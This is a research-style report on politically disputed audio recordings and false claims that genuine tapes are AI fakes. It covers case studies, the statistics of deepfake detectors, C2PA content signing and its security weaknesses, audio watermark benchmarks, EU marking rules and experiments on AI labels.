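In May 2026 the Spanish company Graudio Forensics examined two clips from the YouTube channel Honduras Gate, which attributed them to the former Honduran president Juan Orlando Hernández. One resembles a voice message and the other a phone call. In its report for a private client, *Informe pericial de Autenticidad e Integridad de audio* (2026), the company estimated a 76% probability of AI-generated speech for the first clip and 72% for the second, and called both probabilities high.

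Its other findings do not settle the matter. The first clip contained 64 gaps with no signal and 15 unusual sounds, which the company took as signs of deliberate editing. Somebody may have edited the file, but cutting pauses out of a real voice message would also leave gaps. A heavily edited recording can mislead listeners even if the speaker said every word on it, so the categories "genuine" and "AI-made" may not be enough.

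The second clip had no such gaps. The company considered it suspicious partly because the speakers didn't hesitate or exchange greetings or goodbyes, but an excerpt from a longer call would also lack greetings. The examiner had worked from copies downloaded from YouTube through a conversion website, and acknowledged that a conclusive examination was impossible without the original files and the recording device. One side had commissioned the report, and its precise percentage can make it look much more conclusive than its caveats allow.

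Experts sometimes cannot determine, even tentatively, whether a recording is real. In Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?*, Sam Gregory, who directs WITNESS, describes a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader seems to call for bombing civilians. WITNESS could not prove whether it was real. A speaker who denies that such a recording is genuine is unlikely to be exposed if lying or cleared if telling the truth.

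Ruling out AI may not prove that a recording is genuine, because a human impersonator can also fake a voice. Wojciak and anlen describe a leaked call in which Dorote Yurashvili, a senior Georgian clergyman, appeared to withdraw his support for protesters. Fact-checkers wanted to know whether the voice was synthetic and whether the speaker was Yurashvili. Experts can compare such a call with authentic samples of the person's speech, but there may not be enough samples online for lesser-known officials. One team also made an AI clone of the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure's voice and compared it with a recording attributed to him.

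### Recordings that turned out to be fake

On the night before the 2024 state election in Maharashtra, the BJP posted four audio clips on X that supposedly revealed electoral fraud by its opponents. The voices were purportedly those of the politicians Supriya Sule and Nana Patole, among others. The fact-checkers at BOOM tested the clips and found that at least three were AI voice clones, according to The News Minute's *BJP posts fake AI audio clips of Sule, Patole, alleges poll fraud*.

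A year and a half earlier, the BJP's leader in Tamil Nadu had released the clip of Thiagarajan that three expert teams judged authentic. A voter who always believed the BJP's recordings, or always rejected them, would have been wrong in one of the two cases. Voters in Maharashtra also had very little time to judge the clips, which the party began posting just before 11 p.m.

A fake made to educate people can also mislead them. In March 2024 Obai Alsadig, a Sudanese social media user, made a recording of an invented meeting between leaders of the RSF and a civilian coalition. He told African Arguments that he had given it weak dialogue and wanted to show how easy such fakes were to make. Journalists and Sudan's national television shared it as real.

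The verdicts on one recording may conflict. Shortly before Ghana's presidential election in December 2024, a Facebook video presented "leaked" audio of Mahamudu Bawumia, the vice-president and a presidential candidate, calling Ghanaians "very gullible and weak-minded". PolitiFact judged it fake because the voice did not match his natural way of speaking. Gregory has described a recording of an unnamed politician who called a voter gullible and encouraged lying, and said that it proved to be real. He may have meant a different recording, but if he meant this one, two organisations with experience of such cases reached opposite conclusions, and the clip should be classed as disputed.

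### Arguments from what AI could not yet do

In several of these cases, people partly defended a recording's authenticity by arguing that no AI system could have produced it. Ardol's critics pointed to overlapping voices. DeepMedia's chief executive said in 2023 that text-to-speech systems would find it extremely difficult to reproduce Thiagarajan's southern Indian accent in English so faithfully. The experts in Ghana said that AI could not generate one speech from several angles with the lips, sound and hand movements perfectly synchronized. A Sudanese researcher told African Arguments in 2024 that clones of Sudanese dialects still sounded robotic.

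These arguments were reasonable at the time, but each depended on a limit that newer systems might overcome. For example, a forger can now clone several voices separately and mix them so that they overlap. A listener who accepted these arguments in 2023 may therefore be right to find them less convincing now. We can also infer little from Ardol's failure about how the same denial would fare in late 2026.

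A second recording of the same event, the original file, or confirmation from another person on the call should still help show that a recording is genuine as voice cloning improves. Comparing the voice with known samples is less reliable, because a good clone is designed to match them.

### How many disputed recordings are genuine

The most useful counts come from the WITNESS programme, though they combine audio with video and images. Agunwa and Cobbinah report that a third of the cases sent to it in 2024 involved politicians trying to discredit authentic material by falsely calling it AI-generated. In May 2026 WITNESS gave a figure of about one-third, but this included authentic material that confused members of the public had labelled as AI.

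Wojciak and anlen wrote in December 2025 that the mislabelling of authentic content was rising even faster than AI manipulation. The two published shares do not show such a rise, but they do not disprove it, because the second uses a broader definition and the number of cases may have grown. If anything, an unchanged share under a broader definition would mean that false claims by politicians had become a smaller part of the caseload.

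Neither figure gives the probability that a recording is genuine once a politician has called it fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the programme receives 90 cases, 30 of them genuine recordings that politicians have falsely denied. If politicians have also correctly denied 15 fakes and no other recordings, two-thirds of all denials are false. If they have correctly denied all 60 remaining recordings, only one-third are. Researchers would also need the number of correct denials to work out how suspicious listeners should be of a denial.

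WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of cases yielded no reliable result, because of poor quality, unrepresentative training data for the detectors and similar problems. If the one-third of cases in which genuine material was wrongly called AI came from the same set and did not overlap with these, they would make up about half of the cases with a clear answer. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different publications and may cover different periods.

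The programme receives only material that somebody already disputes, so its counts provide little evidence about political recordings in general. They do show that false claims of AI fakery are a regular part of this work and aren't limited to a few famous incidents.

### The same defence in court

Defendants can make the same claim about evidence in a trial, where judges have tools that voters lack, such as expert witnesses, cross-examination and penalties for dishonesty. Dashti notes that the International Criminal Court had not yet ruled on a deepfake objection, and uses hypothetical examples instead, such as a commander who claims that a recording of him giving an unlawful order was made with a clone of his voice. The court could reject a recording as unreliable and still convict on other evidence. A digital fingerprint can prove that a file has not changed since investigators collected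 it, but not that it was genuine when they did. Courts must also avoid treating a software warning as proof that a recording is fake. In a Georgian case that Wojciak and anlen describe, a detection tool flagged video evidence against protesters as AI because it contained blurred areas and a red circle. Experts explained that these were ordinary editing marks.

### Why successful denials are hard to find

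To count a case as a false denial, a researcher needs good evidence that the recording is genuine. A successful denial can prevent anyone from getting that evidence. Editors may not publish the recording, reporters may move on to another story, or the leaker may refuse to hand over the original. Gregory told Rest of World that journalists and fact-checkers already had to choose which stories to pursue and verify.

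Counting only proven cases can greatly understate how often false denials succeed. Suppose politicians falsely deny 100 genuine recordings and half of the denials succeed. Journalists later prove the recording genuine in 30 of the 50 cases where the denial failed, but in only five of the 50 where it succeeded. A researcher who collects the proven cases will find 35 false denials, of which five worked, and will calculate a success rate of about 14% instead of 50%. These figures are invented, but the calculated rate will be wrong whenever failed and successful denials are proven false at different rates.

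Poor sound quality makes this worse, because noise and compression make a false denial more believable and harder for experts to disprove. Thiagarajan's first clip may be an example. If it is genuine, his denial was false, but a careful list of false denials could not include it because the denial has never been refuted. The second clip is clearer and can be included because experts agreed that it was genuine.

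Ghanaian newsrooms could not forensically analyze the Opoku Prempeh video themselves and had to seek help from abroad. Detection software does worse in languages and dialects that are missing from its training data. False denials may therefore succeed most often, and leave the least evidence, in countries with few forensic experts and little recorded speech in the local language.

A collection of news stories could overstate the success of false denials, even though a collection of proven cases would tend to understate it. Commentators may repeat the memorable story of a politician who survived a damning tape by blaming AI more often than they mention a denial that everyone ignored. Partisans may also announce that a tape is real before anyone has tested it.

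Researchers could reduce these problems by starting with leaks instead of proven lies. They would choose a country and a period, list every leaked political recording that the news media reported, and note how the speaker responded before anyone knew any test results. They would then follow every case, including unresolved ones, and record polling, resignations and election results at fixed intervals. This method would still miss recordings that editors never published because the speaker had persuaded them that the tape was fake.

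## What detectors, signatures and watermarks can prove about a recording

A politician who falsely calls a recording fake can benefit until someone shows that it is genuine. Detectors, watermarks and provenance manifests can all supply evidence about a recording, but they differ in how well they can show that it is genuine. Detectors can miss fakes, and some voice-cloning systems add no watermark, so the absence of a detector warning or a watermark doesn't prove that a recording is genuine. A signed manifest can provide direct evidence that it is, but few secretly recorded calls are likely to have one.

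### What a detector's score means

Developers train a detector on recordings known to be real or synthetic. The detector learns which features of the sound distinguish the two groups and gives each new recording a score, often between 0 and 1. The user chooses the score above which a recording counts as fake, and so faces the same trade-off as a human listener between missing fakes and flagging real recordings.

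A detector score of 0.76 means a 76% chance that the recording is fake only if the developers have calibrated the scores and fakes are as common among the recordings in question as they were in the calibration material. If a detector is perfectly calibrated on a collection that is half fake, but is then used on recordings of which only 1% are fake, a score of 0.76 means a probability of about 3%. The 76% that a forensic company gave for one of the Honduran clips is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what mix of real and fake recordings it was based on.

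Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review about images and video, give a formula for the share of flagged items that are fake. The arithmetic is the same for audio:

share of flagged items that are fake = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of items that are fake, T is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and F is the share of genuine items that it flags. In their example, 1% of items are fake, and the detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine items. Out of 10,000 recordings, it would flag 90 of the 100 fakes and 99 of the 9,900 genuine recordings, so about 48% of the flagged recordings would be fake.

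However, a detector can help a genuine recording only if it passes the recording and that pass is good evidence that the recording is genuine. The table compares the detector in the example with a hypothetical weaker one that catches 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings.

| Share of recordings that are fake | Better detector: flagged recordings that are fake | Better detector: passed recordings that are genuine | Weaker detector: flagged recordings that are fake | Weaker detector: passed recordings that are genuine |
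|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.6% | 99.9% | 5.7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 40.0% | 95.3% |
| 50% | 98.9% | 90.8% | 85.7% | 69.2% |

In the top row, nearly every recording that passes is genuine, but 99% of the recordings tested were genuine to begin with. The bottom row is closer to the case of an anonymous tape that a politician has denied. There, a tape that passes the weaker detector still has a 31% chance of being fake, which is far too high to settle the dispute.

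The better detector passes 99% of genuine recordings and 10% of fakes, so a pass is 9.9 times as likely for a genuine recording. If it passed every genuine recording, that ratio would rise only to 10. How much a pass proves therefore depends almost entirely on how many fakes the detector misses, and developers can't measure this for voice-cloning systems that don't exist yet.

### New generators and damaged sound

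The detector in Müller and Choong's 2026 game missed about 16% of fakes from language-model systems, so it is at most about six times as likely to pass a genuine recording as one of those fakes. Most clips in the game were also much cleaner than a typical leak.

Image detectors can lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar material. Jia and colleagues report that a detector called SAFE averaged 88.4% accuracy on images from 13 unfamiliar generators, but 58.6% on unfamiliar kinds of image. Several detectors that look for frequency patterns or reconstruction errors caught between 0.1% and 46.3% of fakes that had been re-digitised, for instance by photographing them on a screen. A newer method, DRCT, caught 64.3% after its developers adapted it to that set of images.

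The audio equivalent is playing a recording through a loudspeaker and recording it again, which is how the alleged Morales conversation reached analysts. Speech detectors may not lose as much accuracy, but the experts who agreed about Palanivel Thiagarajan's clearer clip disagreed about the noisy one.

Sun and colleagues report that the detection models in the experiment by Warren and colleagues wrongly flagged more genuine speech as fake than the human listeners did, and missed some poor or robotic fakes that the listeners caught. Flagging a genuine recording as fake is particularly damaging in a political dispute, since the person recorded can then cite the software to support a false denial.

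### Twenty detectors and a clip of JD Vance

In March 2025 a muffled recording appeared on TikTok of a voice that sounded like JD Vance, the US vice-president, complaining that Elon Musk was making him look bad. Vance called it "a fake AI-generated clip". For the PolitiFact fact-check *Why you should be skeptical of that ‘leaked’ audio of JD Vance*, Abels (2025) asked the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian to examine the recording. Subrahmanian isolated the voice from the heavy background noise and ran it through 20 detection algorithms. All 20 rated it "likely fake", seven with a higher probability than the other 13.

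Subrahmanian concluded, with suitable caution, that the clip was likely fabricated and "possibly generated via artificial intelligence". The fact-check gives neither the scores nor the algorithms' error rates on muffled speech, so we can't tell how far apart the two groups were or how often the tests would flag an equally muffled genuine recording. Software that isolates a voice also alters the sound, which might have affected all 20 results in the same way.

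Detectors are often trained on the same collections of speech, and an unusual microphone could cause errors in many of them at once, so 20 matching results are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. Jia and colleagues warn that agreement between tests is informative only if we understand what the tests have in common.

The other evidence in this case may be just as important. The people who posted the clip did not say who recorded it, where or when. Some copies on X also seemed to have extra distortion, and Subrahmanian noted that forgers had previously used background noise to confuse detectors. But noise is also normal in a secret recording, so it does little to distinguish a fake from a real leak.

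A politician who wants to deny a genuine recording can run it through many detectors, with a fair chance that at least one will flag it as fake, and not mention the other results. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flags 1% of genuine recordings, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given genuine recording is about 18%. If each wrongly flags 5%, the chance is about 64%. Errors that overlap would lower these figures. Journalists can guard against selective reporting by choosing the detectors before they see any results and publishing all the scores.

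### How a recorder signs an audio file

With a signature, the recording program documents the file when it creates it, whereas a detector looks for traces of forgery afterwards. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. C2PA calls its provenance manifests Content Credentials. According to its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), they work with common audio formats, including MP3, WAV and AIFF.

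C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, describes the process, which for a new sound recording would go roughly as follows:

1. The recording program writes a set of statements about the file, called assertions. They might give the device, the time and the fact that the program has just created the recording.
2. It computes a hash of the audio, a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint of the exact data. Changing even one bit of the audio produces a different hash.
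3. It gathers the assertions, including the hash, into a claim and signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate connects the key to the signer, which could be a phone maker, a software company or a broadcaster.
4. It can obtain a timestamp from an outside service, as evidence that the signature existed by a certain time.
5. It stores the complete manifest in the file. In MP3 and FLAC files, according to the code in docs.rs' *c2pa 0.84.0*, the manifest goes in an ID3v2 tag, the kind that music players read for a song's title.

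If a newsroom cuts a signed 20-minute call to one minute, the original hash no longer matches the audio. An editing program that supports the standard adds a new manifest with a new hash, a note of the cut and a reference to the earlier manifest. A listener can then see that the clip is an excerpt, although they need the full recording to judge whether the cut was misleading.

To check a file, a program called a validator recomputes the hash, confirms that the signature is intact and looks up the signer's certificate. C2PA's guidance describes three main results. "Valid" means nobody has altered the file or the manifest since the signing. "Trusted" means the file is valid and the signer is on C2PA's list of trusted signers. The third is that the validator found no manifest.

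### How a genuine recording loses its signature

Many ordinary actions separate a recording from its manifest. C2PA warns against re-exporting files through programs that remove metadata, and a messaging app may remove it when compressing a voice note. Playing the recording aloud and recording it again creates a new file with no link to the old one. If a program changes the audio but leaves the old manifest in place, the hash won't match the audio, and the validator will report a problem even if every word is genuine.

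C2PA advises people to treat files with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". That is reasonable for a file from an organisation that always signs its recordings, but it is poor advice for a leaked call. As the Bayesian model above showed, missing credentials are little evidence that a leak is fake, even when official recordings are very widely signed. C2PA (2025) describes adoption as opt-in, so many genuine recordings will never have had a manifest.

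### Weaknesses in the checking system

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) independently analysed the security of the standard and concluded that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. Their examples are images, but the faults mostly concern signatures, certificates and timestamps, which audio files also use.

A researcher got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, so validators should have stopped accepting it. Months later, one validator still reported the signature as valid and another as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The standard makes checking for revocation optional, partly to protect users' privacy.

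Golaszewski and colleagues also replaced the timestamp on a signed image, and the validators did not detect the change. The date of a disputed tape can matter as much as the voice, because a politician might have an alibi for one day but not another, or a reliable date might show that the recording existed before anyone had a motive to forge it.

Genuine files can fail the check as well. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. According to the specification, validators can check a signature indefinitely if it has a trusted timestamp, so careful signing might have prevented this failure. But a voter who sees "invalid" next to an old recording is unlikely to think of an expired certificate, and a politician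 can easily present the label as proof of forgery.

C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, released in January 2026, but version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Better rules and software could fix these faults, but the limits on what a signature means are more fundamental.

### A signature describes the file, not the event

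A perfect signature would show that a particular program created a file and that nobody had changed it since. It wouldn't show who was speaking, or whether what they said was true. The developer of ProofCapture, a recording app awaiting release, acknowledges that the app will sign AI-generated speech if someone plays it into the microphone.

A signature from an ordinary recording app rules out later editing, but a sceptic can still claim that somebody played fake audio into the phone through a loudspeaker, which takes no technical skill. To answer that claim, investigators would need other evidence, such as testimony from a person in the room.

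The signer's identity can give a recording the institutional backing that Habgood-Coote considers essential, which the cryptography doesn't provide. An interview signed by a broadcaster has this backing, unlike one signed by an anonymous app user.

Signatures can also protect a speaker who is telling the truth. A minister whose office signs its own recording of a meeting can produce the signed original if someone circulates a doctored version. That original would also make it difficult to deny any embarrassing remarks it contains, so an office that wants to be able to deny such remarks has a reason not to sign.

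### Who signs audio in 2026

Signing is much better established for photographs than for speech. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced that Google's Pixel 10 phones would attach Content Credentials to every photo from their camera app. There is little public evidence that ordinary phone recorders or newsrooms routinely sign speech recordings.

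C2PA runs a programme that tests whether products follow the standard. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. That total covers all kinds of media and includes products that only read manifests, so it isn't a count of audio recorders. Golaszewski and colleagues say that the programme relies largely on what companies report about themselves.

Some specialist apps offer simpler protection. Kiroku's *AI-era audio evidence* describes a voice recorder that computes a hash of each recording and logs when the company's server received it. The hash and log can later show that a file is identical to one that existed at that time. This is useful for someone who expects a dispute, such as a tenant recording a landlord, but someone who captures an outrageous remark by chance will probably be using whatever app came with the phone.

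### The risk to a secret recorder

The details that make a manifest useful to a listener can also help a powerful person find out who made the recording. If six people attended a meeting and only one owns a certain model of phone, the device name may be enough. A location or an exact start time could also narrow the search. Jia and colleagues warn that persistent identifiers can expose confidential activity and vulnerable users, even though they help in investigating abuse.

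C2PA lists privacy among its design goals and strongly encourages developers to let people control what a manifest includes. The standard also lets people redact individual assertions, as long as the manifest declares the redaction. A source could therefore remove a location and keep the rest, but only if they knew the location was there.

It might be safer for the source to give the signed original to a newsroom, which checks it privately and publishes a copy under its own signature. The public would then have to trust the newsroom instead of checking the original signature. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for a source who might lose their job or their freedom. If the newsroom is not secure, removing the manifest altogether may be wiser still.

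### How an audio watermark works

A watermark is part of the sound, so it can survive copying that removes a manifest. AudioSeal, an openly available system from 2024 designed with voice cloning in mind, uses two neural networks trained together. The first generates a very quiet signal to add to a piece of audio. Training pushes this signal towards places where louder sounds hide it from listeners. The second network estimates, frame by frame, which parts of a recording contain the signal.

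AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 different values. A company could use the message to identify the service that generated a voice, but there are too few values to give every recording in a large archive its own number.

*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports an open benchmark of AudioSeal and several rivals. The researchers work for a company that develops provenance software, but they did not develop any of the systems they tested. They used 46 clips, 40 of speech and six of music, each prepared at three sampling rates. The table shows how much of the hidden message survived ordinary MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, and how many of the 46 clips set off the detector when they had no watermark.

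| System | Message bits correct after MP3 | Unmarked clips wrongly flagged | Upper limit on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal, standard | 99.7% | 0 of 46 | 7.7% |
| AudioSeal, streaming | 99.7% | 0 of 46 | 7.7% |
| WavMark | 100% | 0 of 46 | 7.7% |
| SilentCipher | 100% | 1 of 46 | 12% |
| Perth | carries no message | 2 of 46 | 15% |

AudioSeal had the best balance of sound quality, robustness and speed, and marking 1,000 hours of audio cost about $5 in computing. Its two versions performed differently on audio that passed through the low sampling rate of a traditional phone line. The standard version kept 99.9% of its bits, while the streaming version kept 50.5%, no better than chance. Kazempourradi and colleagues attribute the difference to the frequencies of the hidden signals. A phone line preserves sound below 2 kilohertz, where the standard version puts most of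 its signal, but removes the range between about 4 and 6 kilohertz that the streaming version mostly uses.

Finding no false positives in 46 clips is encouraging but weak evidence that AudioSeal rarely flags genuine recordings. If it wrongly flagged 7.7% of them, a test of this size would still have a 2.5% chance of finding no false positives. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would require 3,688 unmarked clips with no false positives. Two other results suggest that the true rate is low. AudioSeal's detector reports the share of frames that seem to contain a watermark, and no unmarked clip scored above 0.24, while the threshold for flagging a clip was 0.8. In a separate test with 400 music tracks, it detected a watermark once in 8,400 trials.

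### What finding a watermark proves

If software with a low false-positive rate finds a voice-cloning service's watermark in a supposed leak, that is good evidence that at least part of the sound passed through that service. A watermark can expose a fake quickly, without the original file.

Finding no watermark does not show that a recording is genuine. The forger may have used a system that adds no mark, or something may have damaged the mark afterwards. Jia and colleagues point out that people can run a model without its marking component, and that one service may not detect another's marks. For example, a detector made for AudioSeal cannot be expected to find a different company's watermark.

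A watermark can also make a genuine recording look fake. C2PA acknowledges that watermarks can "in some cases be removed or spoofed", so someone who wanted to discredit a genuine tape could try to add a watermark that people associate with AI. The false evidence would be convincing because it would come from a tool the public had learned to trust. A checker can reduce this risk by asking the AI service whether it has a record of generating the clip, and investigating further if it has none.

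Honest use of AI could cause similar confusion. C2PA manifests can record minor AI edits as well as fully synthetic content. If a reporter used an AI tool to reduce the noise on a real phone call, the manifest might correctly record that AI had modified the file. A politician could then quote that record without mentioning that the tool had only reduced noise. Anyone publishing a cleaned-up leak would do well to publish the original recording too.

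### Recovering a lost manifest

Watermarks can be used on genuine recordings as well as AI-generated ones. A broadcaster can store a copy of a recording's manifest in an online repository and hide the manifest's reference number in the sound as a watermark. If an app later strips the manifest from the file, software can read the number and look up the stored copy.

An acoustic fingerprint can do the same job without changing the sound. Software computes the fingerprint from features of the recording and searches a database for the closest match, much as a music-recognition app identifies a song. Unlike the hash in a manifest, the fingerprint is meant to stay similar after compression or added noise.

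Kazempourradi and colleagues compared the two methods on audio subjected to 20 kinds of alteration, a much harsher test than the MP3 one. The alterations included loud background sound, telephone filtering, short excerpts and changes of pitch and speed. The AudioSeal watermark returned the exact number for 24% of the altered copies, and the Chromaprint fingerprint identified 67%. At least one of them succeeded for 71%, only four points more than the fingerprint alone. These rates depend on the mix of alterations and would probably be higher for ordinary voice messages.

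Fingerprints worked well on excerpts. Chromaprint ranked the right recording first for every ten-second excerpt of speech. In a simulation of recordings being played aloud and re-recorded, Chromaprint ranked the right recording first for 45% of the copies, and another fingerprint, audfprint, did so for 85%. Both are easy to defeat on purpose, since changing the pitch by a quarter of a semitone was enough to break the match for a typical recording.

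Fingerprints can also match the wrong recording, which would attach someone else's manifest to a clip. Kazempourradi and colleagues set Chromaprint's threshold to falsely match 1% of recordings that were not in the database, and on new material the rate was 1.6%. The risk grows with the size of the database.

Even a correct match doesn't prove that the copy is accurate, so someone still has to compare it with the original. The recovered manifest contains the hash of the original file, which a compressed copy can't match. The fingerprint shows only that the two recordings sound alike, and a system that can match a noisy copy may also match one with a changed word. Kazempourradi and colleagues say that services should present a match as a pointer to a possible source, "never as evidence that content is authentic".

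Comparing a circulating clip with the original can show that it is a fair excerpt or that someone has altered a sentence. A fingerprint search could also help test suspicions like the one that a forger assembled Hemedti's audio message from old recordings. Chromaprint located excerpts of five or ten seconds, and re-recordings, to within half a second in 98.9% of cases. It would be less help with a forgery made from single words, or from speeches that nobody had put in the database.

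Most leaked recordings never had a manifest, so there is none to recover. Recovery is possible only if the person who made the recording signed it and someone registered it in a repository before it lost its manifest. Broadcasters and campaigns can do this routinely, but an official secretly recording on a phone probably won't.

### Laws that require marking

As Kazempourradi and colleagues summarise it, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect the material as AI-generated or manipulated. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular technique or set a maximum error rate.

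Under an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. That deadline passed only days ago, so it is too early to know how well companies are complying. India introduced its own rules on marking synthetic media in February 2026.

The European marking duty applies to synthetic material, so it does not put a mark on genuine recordings. It could help indirectly if most fakes carried a durable mark. Suppose 30% of a certain kind of recording are fake and half of those fakes have a detectable mark. A recording without one would then have about an 18% chance of being fake, down from 30%. But people who forge political tapes can choose their tools, and they have good reason to choose one that leaves no mark. If only one in 20 of their fakes carries a mark, an unmarked recording still has about a 29% chance of being fake, so the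 missing mark is very weak evidence that the recording is genuine.

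## Experiments on labels: do they restore trust in what is real?

A watermark or signed manifest can change what the public believes only if people see the result, usually as a short label next to the recording. Researchers have tested three main types of label. An AI label, such as "AI-generated", describes how an item was made. A provenance label gives an item's origin, such as the broadcaster that recorded it, and any later edits. A misinformation warning marks an item as false or misleading. AI and provenance labels don't establish whether the claim accompanying an item is true, because an AI-generated picture can illustrate a true story and a photograph with an accurate provenance label can have a false caption.

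A label on one item can also change how people judge the items around it. Labeling fakes may make people more likely to believe everything else, and certifying broadcasters' recordings may make an uncertified leak seem less credible. A fair test would therefore measure belief in genuine items with the label, genuine items without it, and fakes. Nearly all the evidence comes from images and text.

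### A "verified source" label on speech

One experiment did test a label on speech. Erscoi and Kinnunen had 47 listeners mark suspicious passages in real and synthetic clips, and showed the words "This originates from a verified source" with about half of the clips. They chose these clips at random, so the label appeared on both real and synthetic speech.

Listeners marked about three percentage points less of the synthetic speech when they saw the label, but the plausible range runs from seven points less to one point more, so the difference could be due to chance. The label also barely changed how people rated the sound of the clips. The published analysis covers only marks on synthetic speech, so it is unclear whether the label protected genuine recordings from false alarms.

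Listeners did spend about 32 seconds less on clips with the label, which suggests they noticed it. Erscoi and Kinnunen think asking people to look for fakes probably weakened the label's influence. The label was also weak because it named no source and gave listeners nothing to check. A label such as "recorded by the BBC" might work better, but nobody appears to have tried one on disputed audio.

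### AI labels on true and false posts

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union whether they believed the claims in 24 social media posts. Half of the posts had human-made images and half had AI-generated ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and the last group saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

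The table compares people who saw no labels with the other two groups combined. The figures are calculated from the published statistical model and describe a typical participant and post.

| Post | Belief without labels | Change with labels |
|---|---|---|
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | +1 point (could be chance) |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | −5 points |
| False claim, human-made image | 28% | +3 points |
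| False claim, AI image | 16% | −3 points |

Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true. This made them less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, but also less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their d′ was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without, a barely statistically significant difference.

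The shortcut would work better for recordings of speech. Half of the AI images in the experiment illustrated something true, but a recording of AI-generated speech is rarely good evidence that the speaker said those words. The five-point loss for true claims is therefore probably larger than the loss AI labels would cause for genuine audio.

The main exception is a genuine recording cleaned up with an AI tool. A magazine creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) had used AI to fit pictures to a page layout but had not disclosed it, fearing that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated. A newsroom that reduced the noise in a leaked call might have the same worry.

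The first row of the table is the closest match to a genuine leak on a platform that labels fakes. In that row, labelling the AI images barely changed belief in true claims shown with unlabelled, human-made images, so it did not restore trust in the real ones.

### The implied truth effect

When a platform puts warnings on some false items, people may assume that it has checked the rest and found them true. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) says the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

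Some of the extra trust is warranted, because labelling fakes leaves fewer of them among the unlabelled items. LeeYouk cites an audit of four large platforms by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which found platform labels on only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified. Suppose that 30% of clips of some kind are fake, and that platforms label a third of the fakes and no genuine clips. The chance that an unlabelled clip is genuine then rises from 70% to about 78%. Someone who believes that platforms label every fake will be certain that the clip is genuine, which is about 22 points more confidence than is warranted.

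The implied truth effect helps people believe a genuine leak, but it also makes unlabelled fakes more believable. People therefore become more trusting without getting better at telling which unlabelled items are real.

It is unclear how strongly AI labels produce this effect. The three-point rise for false claims with human-made images fits it, but true claims with human-made images should also have gained and hardly did. Another explanation, offered by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, is that AI labels draw attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as a real photograph with a false caption. They also note that an earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi found no spillover from AI labels on headlines. For audio, the older tricks would include misleading cuts and human impersonators, neither of which calls for an AI label.

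### AI labels on accurate text

For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tested 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. The participants came from a panel recruited at random from postal addresses, a much better sample than most label experiments use. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report.

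The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation. The experiment therefore found no sign of wider distrust, but because each participant saw only one article, it could not show how people would have judged unlabelled articles beside a labelled one.

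About half of the participants had first read a short introduction to generative AI and its use in journalism. The introduction did not lower the article's perceived accuracy, and it reduced the label's negative effect. The published estimates imply that the label lowered ratings by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the introduction and about 0.08 points among those who had. Wang and colleagues suggest that the introduction made AI seem more normal. This is modest evidence that learning about AI need not increase doubt. But the introduction did not mention deception, unlike the warnings that made viewers doubt a real clip of Mitt Romney.

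*Visible sources and invisible risks*, by Lin and Zhang, tested AI disclosure on science texts with 433 people. In an apparent account of the same experiment, The Debrief reports that disclosure made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. That would make it harder for people to tell the two apart. The result conflicts with the image experiment, in which labels lowered belief in false claims shown with AI images, so it may not hold for other material.

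### Wrong labels on genuine material

A label can also be wrong. In two experiments with nearly 2,000 people, described in The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as "AI-generated"*, Altay and Gilardi found that the label made headlines less credible whether or not they were accurate, and even when a human had written them. People assumed that AI had written the whole article. A false label on a genuine recording might also make listeners doubt it, much as a false fact-check made viewers doubt a genuine video of Frans Timmermans.

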